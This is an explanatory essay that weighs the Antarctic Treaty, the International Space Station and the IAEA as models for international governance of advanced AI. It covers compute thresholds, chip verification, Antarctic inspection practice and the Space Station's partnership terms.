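# The Antarctic Treaty, the International Space Station and the IAEA as models for governing advanced AI

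## What an AI agreement would have to govern, and why these three precedents

People who want states to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together often point to three existing arrangements. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, states with competing territorial claims share a continent for research. The United States, Russia and other partners jointly built and run the International Space Station, an orbiting laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants to check that no one diverts their material to weapons. How much of each arrangement carries over to AI depends on what an AI agreement would have to govern, which is largely chips, the data centers that house them and the files that training produces.

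### How developers make a model

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers make such a model in a training run, a computation that processes a vast body of text, images and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's performance. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both use compute, the computing work that AI chips supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation.

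Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these ingredients and concludes that compute is the easiest for governments to control. Once published, data and algorithms can be copied and shared with almost no effort; in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and read their specifications, and their owners can cut off anyone who should not be using them. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, with the power lines and cooling equipment needed to run them.

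Few firms can make these chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *AI chip supply chain constraints* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls about 90 percent of the most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Even so, a worldwide chip count would mostly cover American property, which affects who would have to let inspectors in.

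Sastry and colleagues name several weaknesses in the case for governing AI through compute. Someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities need far less compute than frontier models. Controlling chips is also much less effective once a model has been trained, because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware and a thief can take the weights. An agreement that relied on compute would therefore have to catch a model before or during training.

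### The size of a training run

Lawmakers already use training compute as a threshold for regulation. California's frontier AI law covers developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model (DLA Piper, 2025), and the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties at 10^25.

To see what 10^26 means in hardware, suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the processor that analysts use as a standard unit. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that the run achieves 40 percent of the peak. Then:

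- 10^26 operations ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

The same developer could use 290,000 chips for ten days, or 2,900 chips for nearly three years. A run at the European threshold would need 2,900 chips for 100 days.

By current standards, 29,000 chips is not many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so the run in the example would have used less than 2 percent of it. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It could finish the run in just over four days at the same utilisation.

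A site like New Carlisle is easy to detect. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But at the same power per unit of compute, a site with 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break a 10^26 limit, would need only about 43 megawatts. Epoch AI finds its sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements. In the United States it generally includes only those that will reach about 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Intelligence agencies have better tools than a research institute, but they could not identify a 43-megawatt site by its size alone.

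A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. First, training runs are growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data came out in February 2025, and its extrapolation of the trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Second, better algorithms and hardware lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites estimates that this cost falls tenfold every two years. If all of that fall came from algorithms, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take 2,900 in two years. A treaty with a fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more runs but miss smaller ones that produced the abilities its drafters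 had worried about.

### Treaties, declarations and verification

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. One on AI might cap the size of training runs. Each party would then make a declaration, its own report of what it has and does, such as how many chips it keeps at an address and what it uses them for. Verification is how the other parties check that the declaration is true and complete. They can check for themselves or send an inspectorate, a standing body of inspectors who work for an organisation rather than for one state. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sets the standard as confidence that a state could detect another's breach, which is less than certainty.

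Finding what a declaration leaves out is usually the harder job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if governments can account for nearly all chips, and confirm that those chips are not being used for a dangerous project, too few remain for a secret one. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of some 20 million. The 29,000 chips in the example are about 0.15 percent of that. A secret run on the scale of Grok 4 would need five times as many for the same 100 days, still under 1 percent, so governments would have to account for more than 99 percent of the total to rule one out.

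Inspectors would also have to judge whether the AI capabilities they found were dangerous. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, contrasts AI with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. The same cluster of chips, however, can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The people best able to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous are also expensive to hire. According to the same publication, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

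Sarin may be an unusually easy comparison. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement over where the line was, and that states drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. If that is right, AI's dual use makes inspection a harder problem but not a new kind of problem.

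### How the comparison arose

Writers were mining nuclear history for lessons about AI well before the public debate began. Grace, for instance, studied in 2015 how the physicist Leó Szilárd had tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison reached a wide audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" for projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Altman and two co-authors wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and they thought that tracking compute and energy use might make it workable. (Altman cited the agency again in mid-2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, alongside aviation-safety rules and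 financial standards.)

The 2023 post also suggested, to less notice, that major governments could set up a single project for many of the existing AI efforts to join. This is a proposal for joint research, which has little in common with inspection, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. States join a shared laboratory because they get something from it, and the hard part is agreeing on money, goals and who may see what. With inspection, states accept inspectors because they want to check on others, but it is hard to secure access to places they would rather keep closed.

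Later writers tried to separate the jobs such bodies might do. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with experts on existing institutions, concludes that it is more useful to ask which functions AI needs than which institution it should copy. Microsoft has a stake in the answer, since it would be subject to any such body. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues had listed eight functions in two groups. The first, research and diffusion, covers safety research, building consensus on risks, developing frontier AI and distributing access to it. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, covers setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute.

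*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models.

| Model | What such a body does | Examples that writers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assesses evidence so that states share a picture of the problem | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus and norms | Gives states a forum to agree on a response | OECD, G7, G20 |
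| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA |
| Enforcement | Prevents dangerous production or spread, often through monitoring | IAEA safeguards |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of crises and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pools money and talent for a common project | CERN (particle physics), International Space Station |
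| Distribution of benefits | Gives poorer or excluded states access | Gavi (vaccines), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The IAEA appears three times, so it is unclear which part of the agency someone calling for "an IAEA for AI" has in mind. The Antarctic Treaty is also hard to classify. Maas and Villalobos mention its environmental committee as an overlooked example of scientific consensus-building, but the treaty's inspection rights would also put it under enforcement.

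Enforcement drew the most proposals and some of the sharpest criticism. Drexel and Depp, whom the review cites, argue that states would probably refuse such intense oversight even if the technology for it worked. Sepasspour and Law note that the IAEA opened in 1957 but gained its strengthened verification powers only in 1997. Joint research had attracted few sustained critiques by 2023, which may reflect a lack of scrutiny more than the idea's merits.

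### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they cluster around four problems.

Some works study the early years of a transformative technology, especially the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and expect rivals to treat a similar AI plan the same way. Others examine security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, most often the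 IAEA, and verification is a recurring concern. Baker is among the more hopeful, arguing that the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if states concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The remaining works look to nuclear power regulation for lessons on domestic safety rules, such as who should pay after an accident.

Critics usually object that AI and nuclear technology differ too much. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the literature does not depend on similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe competition between states. They look for warnings, because it is useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.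 They also cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered giving up national control of a technology, which makes equally bold ideas for AI easier to discuss.

This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but a weaker one of using it to design an agency. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which favours authors who thought the comparison worthwhile. And a proposal to copy IAEA inspection does depend on similarity in three respects: whether inspectors can count the controlled item, whether they can tell when some is missing, and whether states will let them in.

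Advocates cite the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that rivals can set a dispute aside and open their facilities to one another. A Kobe University white paper on Antarctic governance stresses that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica while resisting it elsewhere. Advocates cite the International Space Station as evidence that states that distrust each other can build and run an expensive machine together without handing over their technology, and the IAEA as evidence that international inspectors can check a dual-use technology inside sovereign states.

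## The Antarctic Treaty: claims set aside and every station open to inspection

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the diplomat who led a US inspection in Antarctica in 2020 describes a growing possibility of violence between the three countries. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but each maintained that it had grounds to make one later.

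The treaty came out of the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from many countries took coordinated measurements of the Earth and its atmosphere. Twelve states worked in Antarctica: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to Washington to negotiate a lasting arrangement, and all twelve signed on 1 December 1959. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes the negotiation as very short. The treaty took effect in June 1961.

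The parties wanted inspections for different reasons. The claimants were giving up the chance to enforce their claims, so they needed assurance that nobody would put a military base on the land. Herman Phleger, the lead US negotiator, told the Senate that Antarctica would provide practical experience of international inspection. The United States hoped to use that experience in later agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament, all of which the Soviet Union was then refusing. *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes* (2023) argues that the drafters revived an inspection system that states had largely forgotten since the peace treaties of 1919.

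### What the twelve states agreed

The treaty covers the area south of 60 degrees south. Article I reserves this area for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows soldiers and military equipment for research or other peaceful purposes, which matters because many national programmes rely on their navies and air forces for transport. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, though a station may run on nuclear power.

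Articles II and III continue the practices of the International Geophysical Year. Any party may do research anywhere in Antarctica. The parties also agree to exchange plans, scientists and results, and to make the results freely available, as far as this is "feasible and practicable".

Article IV sets the territorial claims aside without deciding who is right. A state that signs the treaty does not renounce its claim, and it does not have to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force counts as evidence for or against a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If a state builds a station on land that a rival claims, the legal position of both stays the same. Chile and the United Kingdom can therefore both sign while claiming the same stretch of coast.

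Under Article VII, any state with a vote may appoint observers, who must be its own nationals and whose names it must give to the other voting states. In the United Nations text of the treaty, these observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". They may enter every station and examine its equipment, board ships and aircraft where they load or unload, and inspect from the air. Each party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring, so inspectors can compare what they find with what was declared. Under Article VIII, observers answer only to the courts of their own country.

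The treaty gives states the right to inspect one another and has no inspectorate. According to CSIS, the United States insisted on being able to act alone because it had found multinational inspection difficult during the Korean War. A suspicious government can send a team without first persuading a majority, or even an ally.

Article IX gives the twelve original signatories a permanent vote. A state that joins later has a vote only while it carries out "substantial" research in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The parties have never agreed how much research is substantial, and in practice they apply the test when a state first seeks a vote. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news outlet, observed that the 29 states that now have a vote are under no legal obligation to keep up the research that earned it. Measures take effect only when all the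 voting states approve them, so each has a veto.

The treaty has no penalties for violations. If two parties disagree about whether one of them has broken it, Article XI requires them to negotiate. They can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents.

### What sixty rounds of inspection found

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. In 1964 the United States inspected two Soviet stations, among others. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The inspectors published their findings. CSIS credits these early choices with making inspection look routine when it could easily have looked like an accusation.

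States had completed 60 rounds of inspection by 2020. The Argentine diplomat Conde Garrido (2023), in *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas*, counts 335 station visits in those rounds. The United States made 100 of them, the United Kingdom 93 and Australia 46, together about 70 percent of the total. Six of the 29 voting states had never inspected a station. Russia and China have rarely carried out inspections, although Russia joined the United States for two rounds in 2012 and China inspected in 1990 and 2015.

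The visits cluster where travel is easy. Six stations in the South Shetland Islands, just off the Antarctic Peninsula, account for 72 of the 335 visits. Elsewhere, decades can pass between inspections. When Australian inspectors reached Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2020, they were the first on the ground since 1983, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. France's Dumont d'Urville station was not inspected between 1995 and 2023. Over the whole period, states visited between five and six stations a year. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* counts 76 stations in 2020. At that pace, inspectors would need more than 13 years to see each of them once.

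Cost explains much of this. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), governments said it was hard to secure ships and aircraft, money, people who speak the station's language, and experts with weeks to spare. Inspectors also usually call ahead because travel in Antarctica is dangerous. In 2020 the American team kept its destinations secret until about 36 hours before it reached the first station.

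That team went to South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station and a station that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The hosts let it into every part of each one. It found no weapons or military equipment and reported no breach of the rule on peaceful use. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which Article I allows. The team found an environmental study missing at the Chinese site and urged China to submit it, which China did in October 2021. Australian inspectors visited six sites the same season, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* records full access and full compliance at all of them.

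The CSIS study, which covers six decades of inspections, mentions no finding of a military breach. The sharpest recent accusation came from outside the inspection process, when Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the Trump administration believed China had undeclared military personnel at Antarctic bases. He offered no evidence. In January 2026 American inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills unannounced, and the other treaty parties welcomed their report in May.

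This record does not prove that nothing military goes on in Antarctica. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, notes that four Chinese stations can serve as reference points for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and that a ground station at the newest one could collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. An inspector can photograph the antenna, but its appearance does not show who receives the data. Data centre inspectors would have the same problem, because racks of chips look the same whatever model they are training.

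Declarations have worked less well than inspections. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 voting states filed their annual report in each of the ten years before 2023, and that China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party gives the required advance notice of military personnel and equipment. Inspectors often have no declaration to check a station against.

### The mining ban and the year 2048

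The 1959 treaty does not mention minerals. In 1988 the parties agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision, but Australia and France turned against it and it never took effect. In 1991 they adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection instead. Article 7 bans any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The ban has been in force since January 1998, and nobody had mined commercially in Antarctica before then.

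The ban on mining has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. Article 25 of the Protocol allows the parties to amend the ban at any time if all the voting states agree. From 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any voting state may also call a conference to review it. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, as long as that majority includes three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current voting states ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. The ban also stays in place until a binding system exists for deciding whether to allow mining and on what terms.

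A party may withdraw from the Protocol, with two years' notice, only if a conference has adopted an amendment to the mining ban and that amendment has not taken effect three years later. A state that wants to mine would therefore need to win over at least 20 of the 1991 group first, or break its obligations.

The exemption for research could cause trouble sooner than 2048. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reports that Russia has taken credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas. Geologists and oil companies can use the same seismic survey, so whether it counts as research depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

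The Protocol also extended inspection to environmental rules. *Article 14*, as reproduced by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, allows the parties' annual meeting to appoint its own observers, which would be a step towards an inspectorate. National teams, working alone or together, carried out all 60 rounds of inspection in Conde Garrido's count.

### How the veto has worked

Only the inspected state can decide whether to act on an inspection report. It receives the report first and may reply. The report then goes to the other voting states and the next annual meeting, and the treaty's secretariat publishes it. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, describes how nine countries tried to strengthen the follow-up to inspections at the 2014 meeting in Brasília. After reviewing ten years of reports on more than 50 stations, they proposed sensible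 measures such as fire alarms, shared power supplies and better handling of waste water. Some governments objected that having to report on their response would infringe their sovereignty. The meeting agreed on little more than making the reports searchable by station.

The parties have found it just as hard to agree on money. In 2005 they adopted a Protocol annex on who pays to clean up after an accident. Twenty years later it was still not in force, because nine of the voting states, including the United States, China and Japan, had not approved it. In 2022 the parties had promised to decide in 2025 on a timetable for the annex. At the 2026 meeting Japan, the host, was still urging the remaining states to approve it and reported progress on its own approval.

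Daily Maverick reported that the United States registered late for the 2025 meeting in Milan and did little else there, although it had supplied more than a tenth of the significant papers the year before. The UK government's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2026) collects the new measures the meeting adopted. The meeting also took up a proposal from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea to make its proceedings, which are closed to the press, more open. The United States is still interested in Antarctica, however. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) points to the January inspection and to the $700 million that Congress provided for polar research and operations, when the administration had asked for $500 million.

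The 2026 meeting took place in Hiroshima in May. Nearly every voting state wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, but China and Russia opposed it, according to *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026). Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked for voting rights, but none received them. The meeting did adopt two new protected areas, revised plans for thirteen others, and a resolution asking governments to file reports they already owe, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The minutes came out within a month, which may be the fastest publication so far, according to *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026).

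A separate commission governs fishing in the Southern Ocean, also by consensus. In November 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to agree on a new marine protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). The commission promised a network of these areas in 2009 and has created two. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports that members also failed to agree on new precautionary limits for krill fishing.

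The treaty needed consensus, because neither superpower would have signed in 1959 if the others could have outvoted it. The veto now protects the mining ban as firmly as it blocks the penguin listing, so it is hard to drop old rules or add new ones. That suits Antarctica, where the original rules still make sense. It would suit AI much less well, because a compute threshold can go out of date in two years.

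### What an AI agreement could borrow

Few writers on AI have worked out what an agreement modeled on the Antarctic Treaty would contain, so anyone making the comparison has to rely mostly on the treaty itself.

Article IV is probably the most useful part of the treaty. The United States and China disagree about whether American controls on chip exports are legitimate, and some of the chips in China are smuggled. A Chinese company would hesitate to declare those chips if doing so meant admitting wrongdoing. A clause modeled on Article IV could establish that declaring a chip is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that accepting the declaration is not approval of how the owner got it. Both governments could then count chips without giving up their positions on export controls.

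Such a clause would not slow anyone down, though. Under Article IV, building in Antarctica has no effect on territorial claims, but states are still free to build, and they have. China opened its fifth station there in February 2024. A territorial claim also does not weaken while it is set aside. Argentina's has the same legal standing today as it had in 1959. A lead in AI, however, disappears if the leader stops and others continue, and if everyone stops, those who are behind stay behind. For the proposals to halt AI development, the mining ban is a closer parallel than Article IV because it stops an activity altogether.

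The timing of the inspection clause is also worth copying. In 1959 Antarctica had few stations, with little in them to hide. States that arrived later accepted open stations as a condition of working there. Governments could likewise require companies to agree to inspections before they build data centres, while they still need permits, power and chips. Designing a building for inspection is easier than arguing about access once customers have moved in.

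Requiring states to do research before they can vote is a more doubtful model for AI. It would make them contribute something useful before they get a say. The United States and China would qualify at once under any reasonable test of AI safety research, but most of the countries that AI will affect would not. Similarly, South Africa is the only African state with a vote on Antarctica. If decisions needed consensus, each new voting member would also gain a veto.

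The treaty is a weaker model for shared research than its reputation suggests. Its parties share results and sometimes logistics, but individual countries run most of the stations. Decades after the treaty took effect, Spain proposed that the parties jointly set up and run an international station, a proposal that The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls a modest step.

### Where the comparison fails

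Opening stations to inspection carried unusually little risk in Antarctica. Under Article III, scientists are supposed to publish their results, so an inspector who sees everything at a station learns little that would otherwise stay secret. An AI company's most valuable asset is a file that a visitor could copy. Private companies also own most of the relevant hardware and would have to admit officials from a rival state, whereas the treaty's drafters never had to negotiate around a company's trade secrets.

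Antarctic stations are also easier to find than data centres. A station needs ships or aircraft to supply it and stands on a continent with no other industry, while a data centre large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run can sit among warehouses.

Inspection is also easier to accept in Antarctica because the treaty sets territorial claims aside. When the American team flew to the Ross Sea in 2020, it did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area, and under Article IV that was no insult. Nobody disputes which country the land under a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou belongs to. The Soviet Union understood the difference and accepted inspectors in Antarctica while it continued to resist them at home. Press and McGee argue that the Antarctic clause prepared the way for later inspection regimes, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Perhaps it did, but that treaty came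 28 years later. Phleger's hope that Antarctica would soon make inspection acceptable elsewhere did not come true. The two superpowers could not agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 they signed a partial ban without inspections.

### Is it too late for an early freeze?

Someone who favours an Antarctic approach to AI can accept all of this and reply that it is a reason to hurry, because a freeze is easiest to accept before anyone has much to lose from it. Antarctica had little commercial value in 1959, and its military value lay mostly in what the superpowers might do there later, such as installing missiles, so states gave up options they were not using.

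The treaty system's history gives this argument some support. The parties banned military bases, nuclear tests and mining before any of them was established in Antarctica, and the bans have held. They have had much less success regulating krill fishing, which already supports an industry, and tourism, for which they were still discussing a framework in 2026 while visitor numbers grew. The pattern has exceptions. The attempt to list the emperor penguin failed even though no industry depends on leaving it unlisted, so some of the recent deadlock must come from bad relations between the great powers. The parties also created two marine protected areas in waters where fishing was possible.

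It is too late to freeze AI as companies now build it without anyone giving up much. Companies have bought millions of chips and sell what the chips produce, and governments want the companies' models for their armed forces. A freeze at the present level would take something away from all of them, which the Antarctic Treaty avoided doing to its signatories.

A freeze could still apply to something that does not exist yet, such as training runs far larger than any so far. But the ceiling would have to be very high for no run to reach it while governments negotiated. The Antarctic talks took 19 months from Eisenhower's invitation to signature, and the treaty took effect 18 months later. If training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest run would grow about 13-fold in the first 19 months and about 140-fold over the whole 37. A ceiling set at ten times the largest run when talks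 opened would be too low by signature, and companies with runs above it would lobby against ratification.

Governments could shorten the wait by applying the ceiling provisionally from the day they sign, or even from the day talks begin. They could also freeze an activity that does not grow with ordinary business, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That freeze would be much easier to achieve, and it would not restrict the training of more capable models.

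## The International Space Station: building with a rival while guarding technology

Countries in Antarctica mostly run their own stations, but the partners in the International Space Station (ISS) joined their modules into one laboratory, about 400 kilometres above the Earth, and have kept a crew on it since November 2000. The partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states acting through the European Space Agency (ESA). The United States and Russia aimed missiles at each other during the Cold War, and a rocket that launches astronauts uses much of the same technology as a missile.

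President Reagan ordered NASA to build a station in 1984 and invited only friends and allies to join. Canada, Japan and the Europeans signed a first agreement in 1988. On 29 January 1998 fifteen governments, this time including Russia's, signed its replacement, the Intergovernmental Agreement. The Parliament of Canada's *Agreement Among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* contains the text. NASA added a memorandum with each partner agency to settle the details.

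### Who controls what

*Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) describes how the negotiators had to decide whether the station was legally one object or several. They chose several. Each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board. An American in a Russian module therefore remains under American jurisdiction. If an astronaut injures someone from another partner state or damages that state's module, the astronaut's own government has the first claim to prosecute. The other state may prosecute if that government agrees, or if it fails to promise a prosecution within 90 days of their consultations.

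The United States manages the station as a whole. It sets the overall safety requirements and makes sure that the parts work together, while each partner runs its own modules. Under NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), a board of the five agencies tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot agree in time, the NASA chair decides. A partner that objects can ask for consultations and, until they end, refuse to carry out the decision on its own modules, so NASA cannot give orders to the Russian part of the station. The chair also cannot decide political questions, which are left to consultation. An Antarctic-style veto would have been dangerous on the station, because a crew in an emergency cannot wait a year for the next meeting.

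The agreement reserves the station for peaceful purposes but does not define them. Whoever provided a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Like the Antarctic clause on territorial claims, this rule let the parties cooperate without settling their disagreement.

### Shares, barter and the cost

A partner earns the right to use the station by contributing to it. Those that provide laboratories keep part of the space in them and give the rest to the partners that supply power and other services. Canada has no laboratory, but its robotic arm helped to assemble the station, so it gets a small share of everyone's except Russia's. The memorandum sets out the shares:

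| Partner | Main contribution | Laboratory space | Power and crew time outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Solar arrays, laboratory, overall management | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of the European and Japanese | 76.6% |
| Japan | Laboratory, cargo craft | 51% of its own | 12.8% |
| Europe | Laboratory, cargo craft | 51% of its own | 8.3% |
| Canada | Robotic arm | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese | 2.3% |
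| Russia | Propulsion, living quarters, crew and cargo craft | 100% of its own | None; it keeps its own segment's resources |

When the station has a crew of seven, Russia gets the working time of three people and the other partners share the time of four. For accounting purposes, the ISS is two stations docked together, one Russian and one shared by the other partners.

Each partner pays for what it provides. Under the agreement, partners are to keep payments to each other to a minimum and barter where they can. ESA, for example, supplied NASA with two connecting modules, and in return the Space Shuttle carried the European laboratory into orbit. Barter had a political advantage because European governments could spend their contribution in European factories. Partners may also swap or sell their shares.

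The partners also agreed not to sue one another or one another's contractors for damage during station work, and each must make its own contractors agree to the same. If a Japanese cargo craft hit the American laboratory, NASA would pay for the repair. Without this waiver, a partner that supplied one cheap part could be liable for damage to the whole station. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, or claims by injured people or the families of those who die.

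For patent purposes, the agreement treats an invention as made in the country that registered the module where it was made. If an American invents something in the Japanese laboratory, the invention is legally made in Japan. This determines which country's patent law applies, but it does not make the Japanese government the owner. Under the agreement, owning a module also does not imply owning the data produced in it.

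The station never had a fixed total price. The Jamestown Foundation's *Space* (1998) called it a $21 billion project. ESA later put the cost of development, assembly and ten years of operation at about €100 billion, and NASA alone has been spending about $3 billion a year. Every commitment in the agreement depends on funding from a national parliament, and several promised parts were never launched, including an American habitation module.

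Any partner can leave with one year's written notice, but it remains bound by the liability waiver and must still protect other partners' technical data. If Canada leaves, it must also make sure that the United States can keep using the robotic arm, and hand over drawings, software and spare parts. No similar clause covers Russia, whose modules contain the station's main engines.

### Why the partners invited Russia

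By 1993 NASA had redesigned its space station repeatedly but had not launched any part of it. In June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project, 216 to 215. Russia had a working station, Mir, and more experience of long flights than any other country, but very little money after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In December the existing partners invited Russia to join. A year after the narrow vote, the House supported the redesigned station by a margin of more than 100 votes. Logsdon and Millar's NASA-funded assessment, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (2001), counts this as a success for the strategy of using Russia's involvement to win over Congress.

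The Clinton administration also wanted the partnership to limit the spread of missile technology. It feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would go to work for governments that wanted missiles, and it wanted Russia to keep to the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states restrict exports of missiles and the technology for making them. Leon Fuerth, who helped to design the policy, later called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble." The two Russian companies with most to gain from the station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built missile parts. In December 1993 the Federation of American Scientists published an argument that engagement would give Russian institutions their own interest in observing norms against spreading missile technology.

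The barter rule worked among rich partners, but Russia needed cash. The United States first agreed to pay $100 million a year for four years, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). NASA lists what this bought, including up to ten Shuttle dockings with Mir, 21 months of research on board and a Russian docking mechanism. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put NASA's planned purchases from Russia between 1994 and 1997 at nearly $650 million. In October 1998 the Russian space agency, short of money to finish its modules, said NASA would pay another $60 million for research time. The Jamestown Foundation commented that the deal would make Russia a subcontractor rather than a partner.

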